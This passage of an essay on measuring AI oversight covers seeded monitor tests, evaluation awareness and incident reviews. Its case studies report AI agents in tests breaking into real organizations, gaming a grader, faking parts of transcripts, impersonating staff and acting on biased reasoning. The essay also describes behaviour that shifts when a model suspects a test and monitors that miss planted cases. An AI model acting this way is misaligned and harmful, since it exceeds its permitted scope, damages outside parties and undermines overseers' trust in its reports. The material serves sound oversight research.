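One reply is that a model can consider the possibility of a test without acting on it. Anthropic has used tools that read a model's internal states to try to measure whether awareness affects its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by cheema, a writer on the forum LessWrong, quotes the results. Test awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's behavioral audit of Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave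 better or worse, or by how much.

The 43% figure allows a rough check on whether test awareness explains the weakened-sandbox results. Suppose Mythos 5.2 is as prone to misbehavior as Mythos 5, but never misbehaves when test awareness shapes its choice. If awareness shaped its choice in 43% of scenarios, its misbehavior rate would fall from 39% to about 22%. For the rate to fall to 3.1%, awareness would have to shape its choice in about 92% of scenarios. Awareness could therefore explain the whole improvement only if it shaped choices far more often in the sandbox than in the audit, or if merely considering the possibility of a test, as in AISI's 96%, was enough to stop the misbehavior. Both seem unlikely but possible, since the audit and the sandbox test used different transcripts.

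A better reply is to measure the effect by experiment. Anthropic restarted models from points in the middle of its incident transcripts after editing the evidence. When Mythos 5 saw clearer signs that the internet was real, it was more likely to acknowledge possible harm but acted much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 was much less likely to proceed when it saw clues that the attack was unauthorized. A developer could use the same method on a fixed-scenario test and publish the rate with and without signs of a test. If the two rates were close, the 96% would matter much less.

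The objection is also weaker against some measures than others. Random audits sample real work, so they show the behavior the team wants to know about, whatever the agent believes. A seeded test with invented transcripts has no agent present to react. However, the people and AI models doing the monitoring might recognize a planted case and examine it more carefully than they would a real one.

### Failures that nobody thought to plant

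A catch rate covers only the kinds of failure that testers thought to plant, and these tend to resemble failures that people already know about. The choice of cases can matter more than their number. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of planted cases, depending on how the testers generated them. If a developer planted 1,000 cases of the kind that is easiest to catch and the monitor missed two, the confidence interval for the miss rate would be about 0.05% to 0.7%. That interval is narrow, but even its upper end is less than a thirtieth of the 23% miss rate for the hardest kind.

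Fixed scenarios have the same weakness. Anthropic says its pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehavior as severe as the break-ins. It had never tried a hacking exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. The company has since added one, but thinks other gaps probably remain.

This is a serious limitation, but a team can reduce it. Anthropic built some of its new scenarios from incidents at other companies, which widens the range beyond its own experience. The team can also report the catch rate for each kind of case separately. Suppose it plants 50 cases of each of four kinds and catches 48, 46, 45 and 11. The overall catch rate is 75%, but monitoring misses 78% of the last kind.

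New scenarios make trends harder to interpret, because a rate can change when the test changes. The team could keep a set of old scenarios for comparisons and report results on new ones separately. It should also keep both sets out of training, so that a model can't improve its score by learning the test. Anthropic used scenarios held out of training for this reason when it measured how often its models twist evidence to justify their actions.

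The team also has to repeat its seeded tests for every new model, even if the monitor stays the same, because a catch rate of 80% for last year's agents may not apply to this year's. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch misbehavior are weakening, some faster than expected.

### Simpler operational measures

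Few organizations will run all these tests every quarter, but most can track some simpler figures.

The share of incidents found internally is the easiest to calculate. Of the six disclosures from 2026 with public dates, the organization running the agents found four itself, but only two through routine monitoring, so the share depends on whether a retrospective search counts. Outsiders also find some incidents. Anthropic reports that a partner observed Mythos 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox during external testing.

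The share of known incidents that a company finds internally is more useful for outages, which customers report, than for AI incidents, which outsiders may not notice. If outsiders notice none, the share will be 100% even if the company's monitoring catches only one in five incidents.

One extreme delay can't distort the share of incidents noticed within a fixed time, such as 24 hours, but detecting a rise in that share from 60% to 80% still takes about 79 incidents in each period. The team's log would need more than nine months to collect that many. Incidents discovered later count as failures in the quarter when they happened, so the figure for a recent quarter will tend to fall as old incidents come to light. With planted cases, the team could collect 79 results in a week and wouldn't have to revise them.

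Monitoring coverage is the share of activity that monitoring examines. A team that logs all its activity can calculate coverage exactly, without waiting for incidents. Coverage limits detection. If monitoring examines a random 20% of runs, it can't catch more than about 20% of incidents. But high coverage doesn't guarantee a high catch rate. If monitoring examines a random 80% of runs and catches 70% of the incidents in them, it catches about 56% of all incidents.

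An overall coverage figure can also hide a gap where the risk is greatest. Anthropic had been expanding its monitoring of internal agents before the break-ins, but says this work did not cover tests, especially those run by outside parties. All four break-ins happened in tests built by one outside partner. Anthropic would have learned more from separate coverage figures for internal work, its own tests and partners' tests. AISI had a similar gap. It paused its riskiest hacking tests after its July incident, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists real-time monitoring among the changes AISI made before resuming most of its testing.

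A service level objective sets a target for one of these measures. The team might aim to examine at least 99% of agent runs, or to notice at least 95% of planted cases within 24 hours. If it plants 100 cases a month and its true rate of noticing them in time is 97%, it will miss the 95% target by chance in about 8% of months. If the true rate drops to 90%, it will miss the target in about 94% of months, so a decline that large would usually show up in the first month. The target works only if the planted cases stay equally difficult, and a team whose bonus depends on the result shouldn't write them.

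## Incident reviews: how they work and whether they help

A seeded test can show the oversight team that its monitoring misses a certain kind of case, but it can't show why an agent could use someone else's password for 15 days before anyone checked. Finding that out requires an incident review, a structured qualitative study of one event that uses records and interviews to learn from it. Some software engineers want reviews to replace averages such as MTTR. Reviews answer questions that averages can't, but there is limited evidence that they make organizations safer.

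### Shallow data

The best-known case for the change comes from John Allspaw, a software engineer who studies how people handle outages. In an essay for Adaptive Capacity Labs, a consultancy he co-founded, he begins with an incident that lasted 54 minutes. He then adds the time of detection, the date, and the same figures for other incidents over six months. These produce a chart and some averages, but a reader still can't tell how the engineers worked out what was wrong or chose a fix. Allspaw calls such figures "shallow data". He accepts that they are valid, but two incidents of the same length can differ widely in how surprising they were and how risky it was to try to end them.

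Allspaw's objection differs from Davidovič's. Davidovič's simulations showed that averages are noisy, and a company with enough incidents can overcome noise. Allspaw thinks incidents have too little in common for an average to describe them, so his objection would still apply to a company with a million incidents.

Allspaw gives examples of details that a log records poorly. An incident can be over before anyone detects it. People can revise its severity up or down while they work on it, a confident fix can make things worse, and the tool engineers need for the repair may be what broke. He would rather companies asked when their engineers call for help, which data sources they distrust, and whether they believe they have the authority to shut something down. The question about authority matters for AI oversight. OpenAI staff traced an alert to the agents' message board weeks before the Hugging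 Face break-in and decided that the test didn't need to stop. Nobody can tell from the time to detect, whether 8 days or 68, if those staff felt able to stop the test.

Allspaw goes too far when he writes that organizations learn "next to nothing" from shallow data alone. Azure's detection times, for example, led it to start tracking the share of outages that monitoring detected. Allspaw's consultancy also sells the deeper analysis he recommends.

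Nash takes up Allspaw's argument and suggests four things to collect in place of average durations:

- service level objectives and other feedback from customers
- the number of people, tools and groups involved in each incident
- themes and narratives that recur across incidents
- near misses

Only the first two are easy to count, and the other two depend on someone doing reviews.

### One incident, step by step

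*Howie*, a guide by Maguire, Jones and Huerta Granda published by the software company Jeli, sets out a detailed method for such reviews. The name is short for "how we got here". The guide divides a review into eight steps, from assigning an investigator to distributing the findings. The oversight team could apply these steps to the incident with its borrowed password. The details below are invented.

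The team first has to decide whether the event is worth reviewing. Maguire and colleagues think people can learn from every incident, but they would spend the most time on severe incidents, very public ones and substantial near misses. The borrowed password did no known harm, but it qualifies as a substantial near miss because an agent with an engineer's access could have done a great deal of harm in 15 days.

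The investigator should know the system and be trained in interviewing, but should not have worked on the response or have authority over the people involved. Someone who took part may be biased, and people may not admit confusion to their boss. A small company may have nobody who fits, and the guide's only advice for that case is that staff try to think like outsiders.

Next, the investigator collects chat messages, alert logs, on-call schedules and background on the people involved, such as how long they have worked with the system. The guide is about ordinary software, so an AI oversight team would need to add the agent's transcript, its instructions and permissions, and the monitor's records of it. The investigator reads everything and tags the important moments. Some teams use only a few tags, such as detection, diagnosis and repair. Others also tag when someone proposed or disproved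 an explanation. Two basic tags are "narrative", for events that belong in the story, and "participant follow-up", for anything to ask about in an interview.

The tagged moments become a timeline. This one has a column for what people could see at the time.

| Day | What the investigator knows now | What people could see then | Question for an interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent finds an engineer's password in a shared file and logs in | A normal login from the engineer's account | Who looks at login records, and for what? |
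| 3 | The monitor flags one of the agent's commands | A permitted command from a trusted account, among 60 flags that day | What does a worrying flag look like? |
| 9 | The logins continue while the engineer is on vacation | Activity that a colleague takes for a scheduled job | When do you ask about something odd, and whom? |
| 16 | The engineer returns and finds logins nobody can explain | The same | What made you check? |

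The third column shows that even a careful reviewer would probably have dismissed the flag on day 3, although the second column alone makes the dismissal look careless. Showing reviewers whether an account's owner is at work is therefore a more promising fix than telling them to be more careful.

Reviewers use interviews to fill gaps in the records by drawing out knowledge that experienced people use but never write down. Asking "What did the screen show?" is likely to get a more useful answer than "Why did you dismiss the flag?", which sounds like an accusation. Maguire and colleagues call their approach "blame-aware" rather than blameless, because people tend to blame one another and a review goes better if everyone admits it. They also advise interviewing people soon after the incident, while memories are fresh.

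The investigator then writes a draft, which the guide calls a calibration document, and shows it to the participants. They can correct it before the review meeting, so nobody is surprised there. PagerDuty, which hosts a version of the guide, recommends limiting the meeting to two to five themes, even if the draft has more. Its sample agenda leaves next steps until last or moves them to a separate meeting. That seems wise, because groups often stop asking what happened once they start listing fixes.

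The final report describes how the event happened and should be shared outside the team. The team also has to follow up on the actions it agreed to. For the password, it could have a test agent log in with an absent engineer's account ten times and see whether the new check catches each attempt. If the check catches all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, but the team will know far more than it would from a ticket marked "done".

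A full review takes 58 hours of staff time if the investigator spends 40 hours on it and six other people spend three hours each. Reviewing all 25 incidents from a quarter this way would occupy about three people full-time. PagerDuty describes companies that start with a lighter version and add steps such as interviews as support for the process grows.

### Root causes

Many organizations do a root cause analysis, in which investigators trace an incident to its underlying cause and remove that cause. Nash objects that a root cause creates an artificial stopping point and can lead to blame, and quotes the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who calls the root cause "simply the place where you stop looking any further".

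In the borrowed password incident, the cause could be the engineer who left the password in a file, the company that allowed passwords in files, the training that produced an agent willing to use one, or the reviewer who dismissed the flag. Changing any of these would have prevented or shortened the incident. An organization that has to name a single cause will be tempted to choose whichever is easiest to change, or the person with the least power to object.

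The two methods overlap in practice. A good root cause analysis lists several contributing factors, and whether the investigators keep asking questions matters more than what the method is called. Sometimes a single technical cause is clearly the most urgent thing to fix. All four break-ins by Anthropic's models happened because a misconfigured test environment was connected to the internet, and Anthropic believes none would have happened with proper isolation. But if its investigators had stopped there, they would not have learned why the models attacked real companies once they could reach them.

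### The outage that never happened

A review can study an event that no incident statistic would register. GitLab's *The Consul outage that never happened* (2019) describes a problem with Consul, the software that GitLab's servers used to find one another. The problem began to surface when a database engineer restarted a server in a test environment and it could not reconnect. The security certificate that Consul relied on had expired, and GitLab had lost the key needed to renew it.

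The live site had the same expired certificate and should have been down. A small test showed that it was running only because its servers had connected before the certificate expired and had stayed connected. Any interruption to those connections would have made the servers reject one another. The engineers could avoid this only by changing a setting on 255 of their 271 servers and restarting Consul on all of them at the same moment, but their usual tools made changes gradually.

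GitLab's engineers spent a day testing options and left written instructions for colleagues in Europe in case the site failed overnight. They eventually used an old Linux command to schedule the restart on every server. Consul was unavailable for about eight seconds. Customers noticed nothing, so the event would add zero minutes to GitLab's downtime.

Nash marks what the account reveals about GitLab. Nobody on the team knew that the key was missing. The certificate came from a trial installation that was never meant to support the live site, which is why there was no alert for its expiry, according to GitLab's own analysis of the event, the *RCA*. Whoever set up the installation belonged to a production team of four engineers, plus three newcomers who were still settling in. The engineers didn't understand why the site was still working, and some of their attempts to investigate made matters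 worse. These problems aren't specific to certificates, so the lessons could apply to other systems that began as experiments.

Near misses are often easier to study than incidents. Fred Hebert, an engineer whom Nash quotes, finds them generally more worthwhile because they come without the blame and pressure that follow an outage. In AI oversight, they are also more common than break-ins. The team's filter may block a dangerous command every week, and after each block the team can ask why the agent tried it and what would have happened without the filter.

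Studying a near miss may not prevent the next failure. In November 2022 a problem with Consul took GitLab's whole site down for 33 minutes (GitLab, *2022-11-30*, 2022). (The page gives 01:09 as both the start and the end of the disruption, but another line puts the start at 00:36.) According to GitLab's review, an engineer was doing routine development work with a tool that behaved unexpectedly when it acted on the live system. Since this trigger was different from the one in 2019, the outage doesn't show that the 2019 study failed, but it shows that a company gains little if it learns only about expired certificates from an event that also revealed how much depended on Consul.

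### How Anthropic's explanation changed

When Anthropic disclosed its first three break-ins in July 2026, it described them as closer to operational failures. Its models appeared to have attacked real organizations because they believed, based on their instructions, that these were part of a simulation. The main evidence was the models' written reasoning, in which they regularly described the internet as simulated.

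Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew this explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs, partly because it wanted to publish quickly. The new assessment identifies two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its next action. The other is recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

Investigators reached this view by checking the models' statements against other evidence. They showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 the results of individual commands from the incident, without the preceding history. These copies were much more likely to recognize a real system than the model had been during the incident. In several places, Mythos 5 had responded to signs that the system was real by noting that its next step would work whether it was real or not. When questioned later, it admitted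 possible harm more readily if investigators told it that no outside observer would see the answer. The model's internal activity gave only weak evidence that it was less sure than it sounded.

The three incidents turned out to need different explanations:

- Mythos 5 disregarded strong evidence that the internet was real.
- An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was using a complete replica.
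- Claude Opus 4.7 knew that it was attacking a real company, but assumed that the exercise allowed it.

A warning that the internet is real might have helped with the research model, but it would have given Opus 4.7 no new information. A clear list of permitted targets would have been more useful for Opus 4.7.

The research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified its mistake. But when Anthropic restarted it from earlier points in the run, it continued the attack in most cases, so the good outcome may have been luck. Anyone who read only the original transcript might have credited the model with good judgment. Reviewers can often replay an AI incident in this way to see how frequently the agent would have acted differently. This is probably the greatest advantage that reviews of AI incidents have over reviews in other fields, since a plane crash or a hospital death can't be replayed.

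*Model Incrimination* tests a similar method, which has two steps, in six environments where models behave badly. Investigators read a model's reasoning to form hypotheses about its motives, then change the environment to test them. Nobody knows the true motive, so they look for separate experiments that support the same answer. A related essay, *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, observes that in the published cases, a closer look at alarming behavior has mostly turned up benign explanations. At Anthropic, a closer look had the opposite effect, so reviewers shouldn't presume either outcome.

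The reassessment is limited because Anthropic was examining its own models and found no single cause in their training for the biased reasoning. It also has not studied the fourth break-in, from January, in the same depth.

### Investigators from outside

Anthropic has also asked METR to investigate all four break-ins. Anthropic says the agreement lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The first term was eight weeks, and the two organizations can extend it. That term should have ended by now, but METR does not appear to have published any findings. According to Anthropic's July disclosure, Irregular, the partner that built the tests, was conducting its own investigation.

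For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the Hugging Face break-in. They had about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted to their shared board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

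The investigation changed the accepted explanation of the attack. OpenAI first said, according to The Decoder, that the agents broke in to steal the solutions to a hacking test. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the test was graded. Each agent had to obtain a secret string by exploiting a particular flaw in a program. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the strings without exploiting anything, but they wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject this. OpenAI had no such check, so they could have had perfect scores at once. The test's designers estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way, and METR found that agents with impossible tasks were usually the ones that started to cheat. If theft had been the motive, a developer might only have hidden the answers better,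 but METR's findings suggest removing the impossible tasks as well.

The scope left out much that matters for oversight. OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, and METR did not examine the company's own investigation or its planned fixes. So the report can't answer the questions Allspaw would have asked first: why a team that saw agents exchanging messages in May did not raise the alarm, and why staff let the test continue after the June alert.

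There was also too much material for people to read in full, so METR had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents. These overlooked a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between two sets of transcripts in another. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Worse, the model that did the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, was the same model as about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no lies but isn't confident that it would have. The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because agents had faked small parts of about 7% of them.

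OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing for its analysis. It acknowledges that it knew while drafting that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its judgment calls, but it stands by its conclusions.

Terms differ a lot between engagements. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but removed nothing from it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerned the pace of research, not an incident. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers could only partly check the assessment's conclusions.

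Two small organizations made a review credible in a different way, by each publishing an account of the incident on the same day. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes an October 2026 test in which the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of the research group Epoch AI, tried to break into its database and impersonated its staff. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they noticed and twice returned to the real one. Trajectory's account covers its own failures, including a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed that evaluators get consent before tests, monitor them actively and report fully afterwards.

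Neely thinks both sides were honest because each knew the other would publish. This seems plausible, though two reports are little evidence and both groups had reputations to gain. OpenAI's terms denied METR access to organizational details like Trajectory's medical leave. The AISI incident in July also has accounts from two sides. AISI published its own report in August. Anthropic, whose model was involved, was still planning its assessment of those transcripts in September and has since published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*. Most incidents inside a company involve no second party that could write its own account.

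### Evidence from debriefs and hospitals

Studies of debriefs, in which a team discusses a task it has just finished, provide good evidence that reviews help. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples with a total of 2,136 participants and found that people who had debriefs outperformed those who didn't by 0.67 standard deviations on average. If performance follows a bell curve, the average participant with a debrief does better than about 75% of those without one. Reports of a "25% improvement" appear to refer to this rise from the 50th to the 75th percentile, not to 25% fewer errors. A larger meta-analysis (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) covered 61 studies of after-action reviews, the military's name for debriefs, and found an effect of 0.79 standard deviations.

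These effects are large, but debriefs differ from incident reviews in AI oversight. After a debrief, the same people usually do a similar task again soon, often in training, and researchers can score the result. An incident review is meant to prevent a rare event that may happen a year later to different people and involve a different model. The studies are evidence that structured discussion improves team performance, so it may also improve how well engineers respond to an alert, but they don't show that reviews reduce the number of break-ins.

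Hospital studies are closer to the oversight team's problem because they deal with real, rare and serious events, but their findings are much less encouraging. Kellogg and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, examined 302 analyses from eight years at an American academic medical center. The most common solutions were training, process changes and reminders of existing policy, and the same types of event kept happening. Hibbert and colleagues (2018), in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, graded 1,137 recommendations from 227 analyses in the Australian state of Victoria. They rated only 8% as strong, meaning likely to work without depending on people's memory or attention.

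Neither study had a comparison group, so harm might have been worse without the analyses. Recurrence is also a strict test, because a large hospital will see some types of event again even if their rate has halved. The studies do show that a thorough investigation can still end in just a reminder to be careful. An AI company could easily make the same mistake by adding a line to an agent's instructions when it should have removed the agent's access.

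In 2022, England's health service introduced the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, under which hospitals no longer have to investigate every incident above a severity threshold in the same way. They plan which incidents to study in depth and choose a method for each. Evaluations appear to have dealt mainly with how hospitals put the framework into practice, and give no estimate of its effect on patient harm to compare with the debrief results. That effect would be hard to measure because the service replaced its national reporting system in the same period, so a change in recorded incidents could come from either reform. AI developers could use the framework as a model for choosing fewer, deeper reviews, but there is not yet proof that this works.

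A randomized trial could partly test whether structured incident reviews help AI oversight teams. Researchers could randomly assign some teams to do reviews and others to continue as before, then give all of them the same simulated incident and score their responses. If reviews had an effect of 0.67 standard deviations, the trial would need about 35 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. A single developer is unlikely to have 70 oversight teams, so several would have to take part.

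### Counting reviews

A manager who can't measure the effect of reviews can still count things about them, but all of those counts could improve while safety stays the same or gets worse.

| Measure | Why it might improve with safety | Why it might improve without it |
|---|---|---|
| People, tools and groups involved in each incident | Responders know whom to call | Nobody asks for help |
| Readers of each report | Lessons spread to other teams | The incident made a good story |
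| Themes that recur | The company fixed an underlying problem | Reviewers chose other incidents or other labels |
| Actions completed | Weaknesses get fixed | The team chose easy actions |
| Actions checked by a test | The fixes work | The test was too easy |

The number of people, tools and groups involved in an incident measures coordination cost, the effort people spend working together during it. It can reveal a real burden, but it is useful only for incidents that people noticed and tried to resolve. The borrowed-password incident would have looked very good by this measure, because almost nobody was involved for 15 days. As a quick informal check, IT Revolution suggests asking several employees what counts as an incident. If their answers differ widely, coordination costs are probably high.

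Readership is better evidence that reviews help if readers act on what they read. IT Revolution quotes an engineer who changed the design of an unrelated project after reading a review. The team could count design changes that cite a review. That count would be lower than page views but harder to inflate by accident.

When there are only a few reviews per quarter, a change in how often a theme appears may be due to chance. Suppose "nobody knew who could stop the agent" comes up in four of six reviews one quarter and two of six the next. If nothing had changed, a difference at least that large would still occur 57% of the time. The theme is still worth acting on, because a company doesn't need evidence of a trend to decide that somebody should have the authority to stop an agent.

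Completed actions are the easiest measure to count and to game. A team that sends nine reminders but doesn't remove passwords from shared files has completed 90% of its actions while skipping the only important one. GitLab's engineers restarted their servers with certificate checks turned off, which they described as a temporary measure until they had a proper fix. If a tracker had closed the action at that point, it would have hidden that the proper fix, the more important half of the work, was still unfinished. Checked actions are the strongest of these measures, provided that someone other than the person responsible for the fix designs the check.

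### Hindsight, selection and self-interest

Incident reviewers know the outcome, which makes warnings look clearer than they were. A timeline of what people could see at the time helps, but the investigator who writes it also knows the outcome. The team can test for hindsight bias by mixing a flag someone dismissed before the incident with 20 others from the same week and giving them all to colleagues who haven't heard about the incident. If most of the colleagues also dismiss that flag, the original decision was normal, and the fault lies in what the monitor displays.

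Choosing which incidents to review creates another bias. If a team reviews only dramatic cases, the themes it identifies will describe only those cases. Each quarter, it could choose four incidents for their importance and two at random. Over several years, the random ones would show what ordinary incidents have in common. Even a random choice covers only incidents that somebody found, so the team should also review some that turn up in retrospective searches, which are the most likely to show why monitoring fails.

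The most serious concern is that companies investigate themselves. GovAI recommends that the law require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make it possible to tell which agent did what, and plan fixes. Someone would then check that they had made them. The Decoder reports that METR had proposed in July that companies systematically log cases of agent misbehavior and open the worst to deeper investigation. The proposal, summarized on METR's list of updates, also covers the access investigators would need and how they should share their findings.

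Outsiders can test fixes as well as explain failures. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities. Their work showed how well the oversight performed, which was one of the things METR's earlier terms had excluded.

In October 2026, three US federal agencies published guidance on incidents in the training and testing of advanced agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not outsiders are harmed (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). This would probably cover the case in which one of Anthropic's models was supposed to fill out a practice form and instead filed 20 incomplete visa applications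 with the State Department. The guidance defines near misses separately. It asks developers to keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agents did, analyze root causes, write after-action reports and strengthen controls before restarting. Tamper-resistant logs look especially sensible after the faked transcripts at OpenAI. But the guidance is voluntary, so it doesn't provide the independence that GovAI wants.

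Candid reports can expose a company to lawsuits and criticism. Hoefer points out that an honest report shows what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which helps someone suing the company as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident. In July, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, which Anthropic detected only in late September. When Anthropic disclosed the incident, the police criticized the delay. GovAI proposes trial "safe harbor" arrangements to protect companies that report early and candidly. The terms would need to be written carefully, because broad protection could also shield a company that had ignored the same problem for months.

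The board also can't tell from six good reviews one quarter and six the next whether oversight improved. Allspaw would probably answer that the board is asking for the wrong thing, but it still has to decide whether to spend more on oversight. A review can help by supplying material for tests in which the total number of cases is known. The team could write variations on the borrowed-password case, with different accounts, servers and cover stories, and plant a new set of equal difficulty each quarter. The board could then see whether the catch rate for that kind of case was rising.
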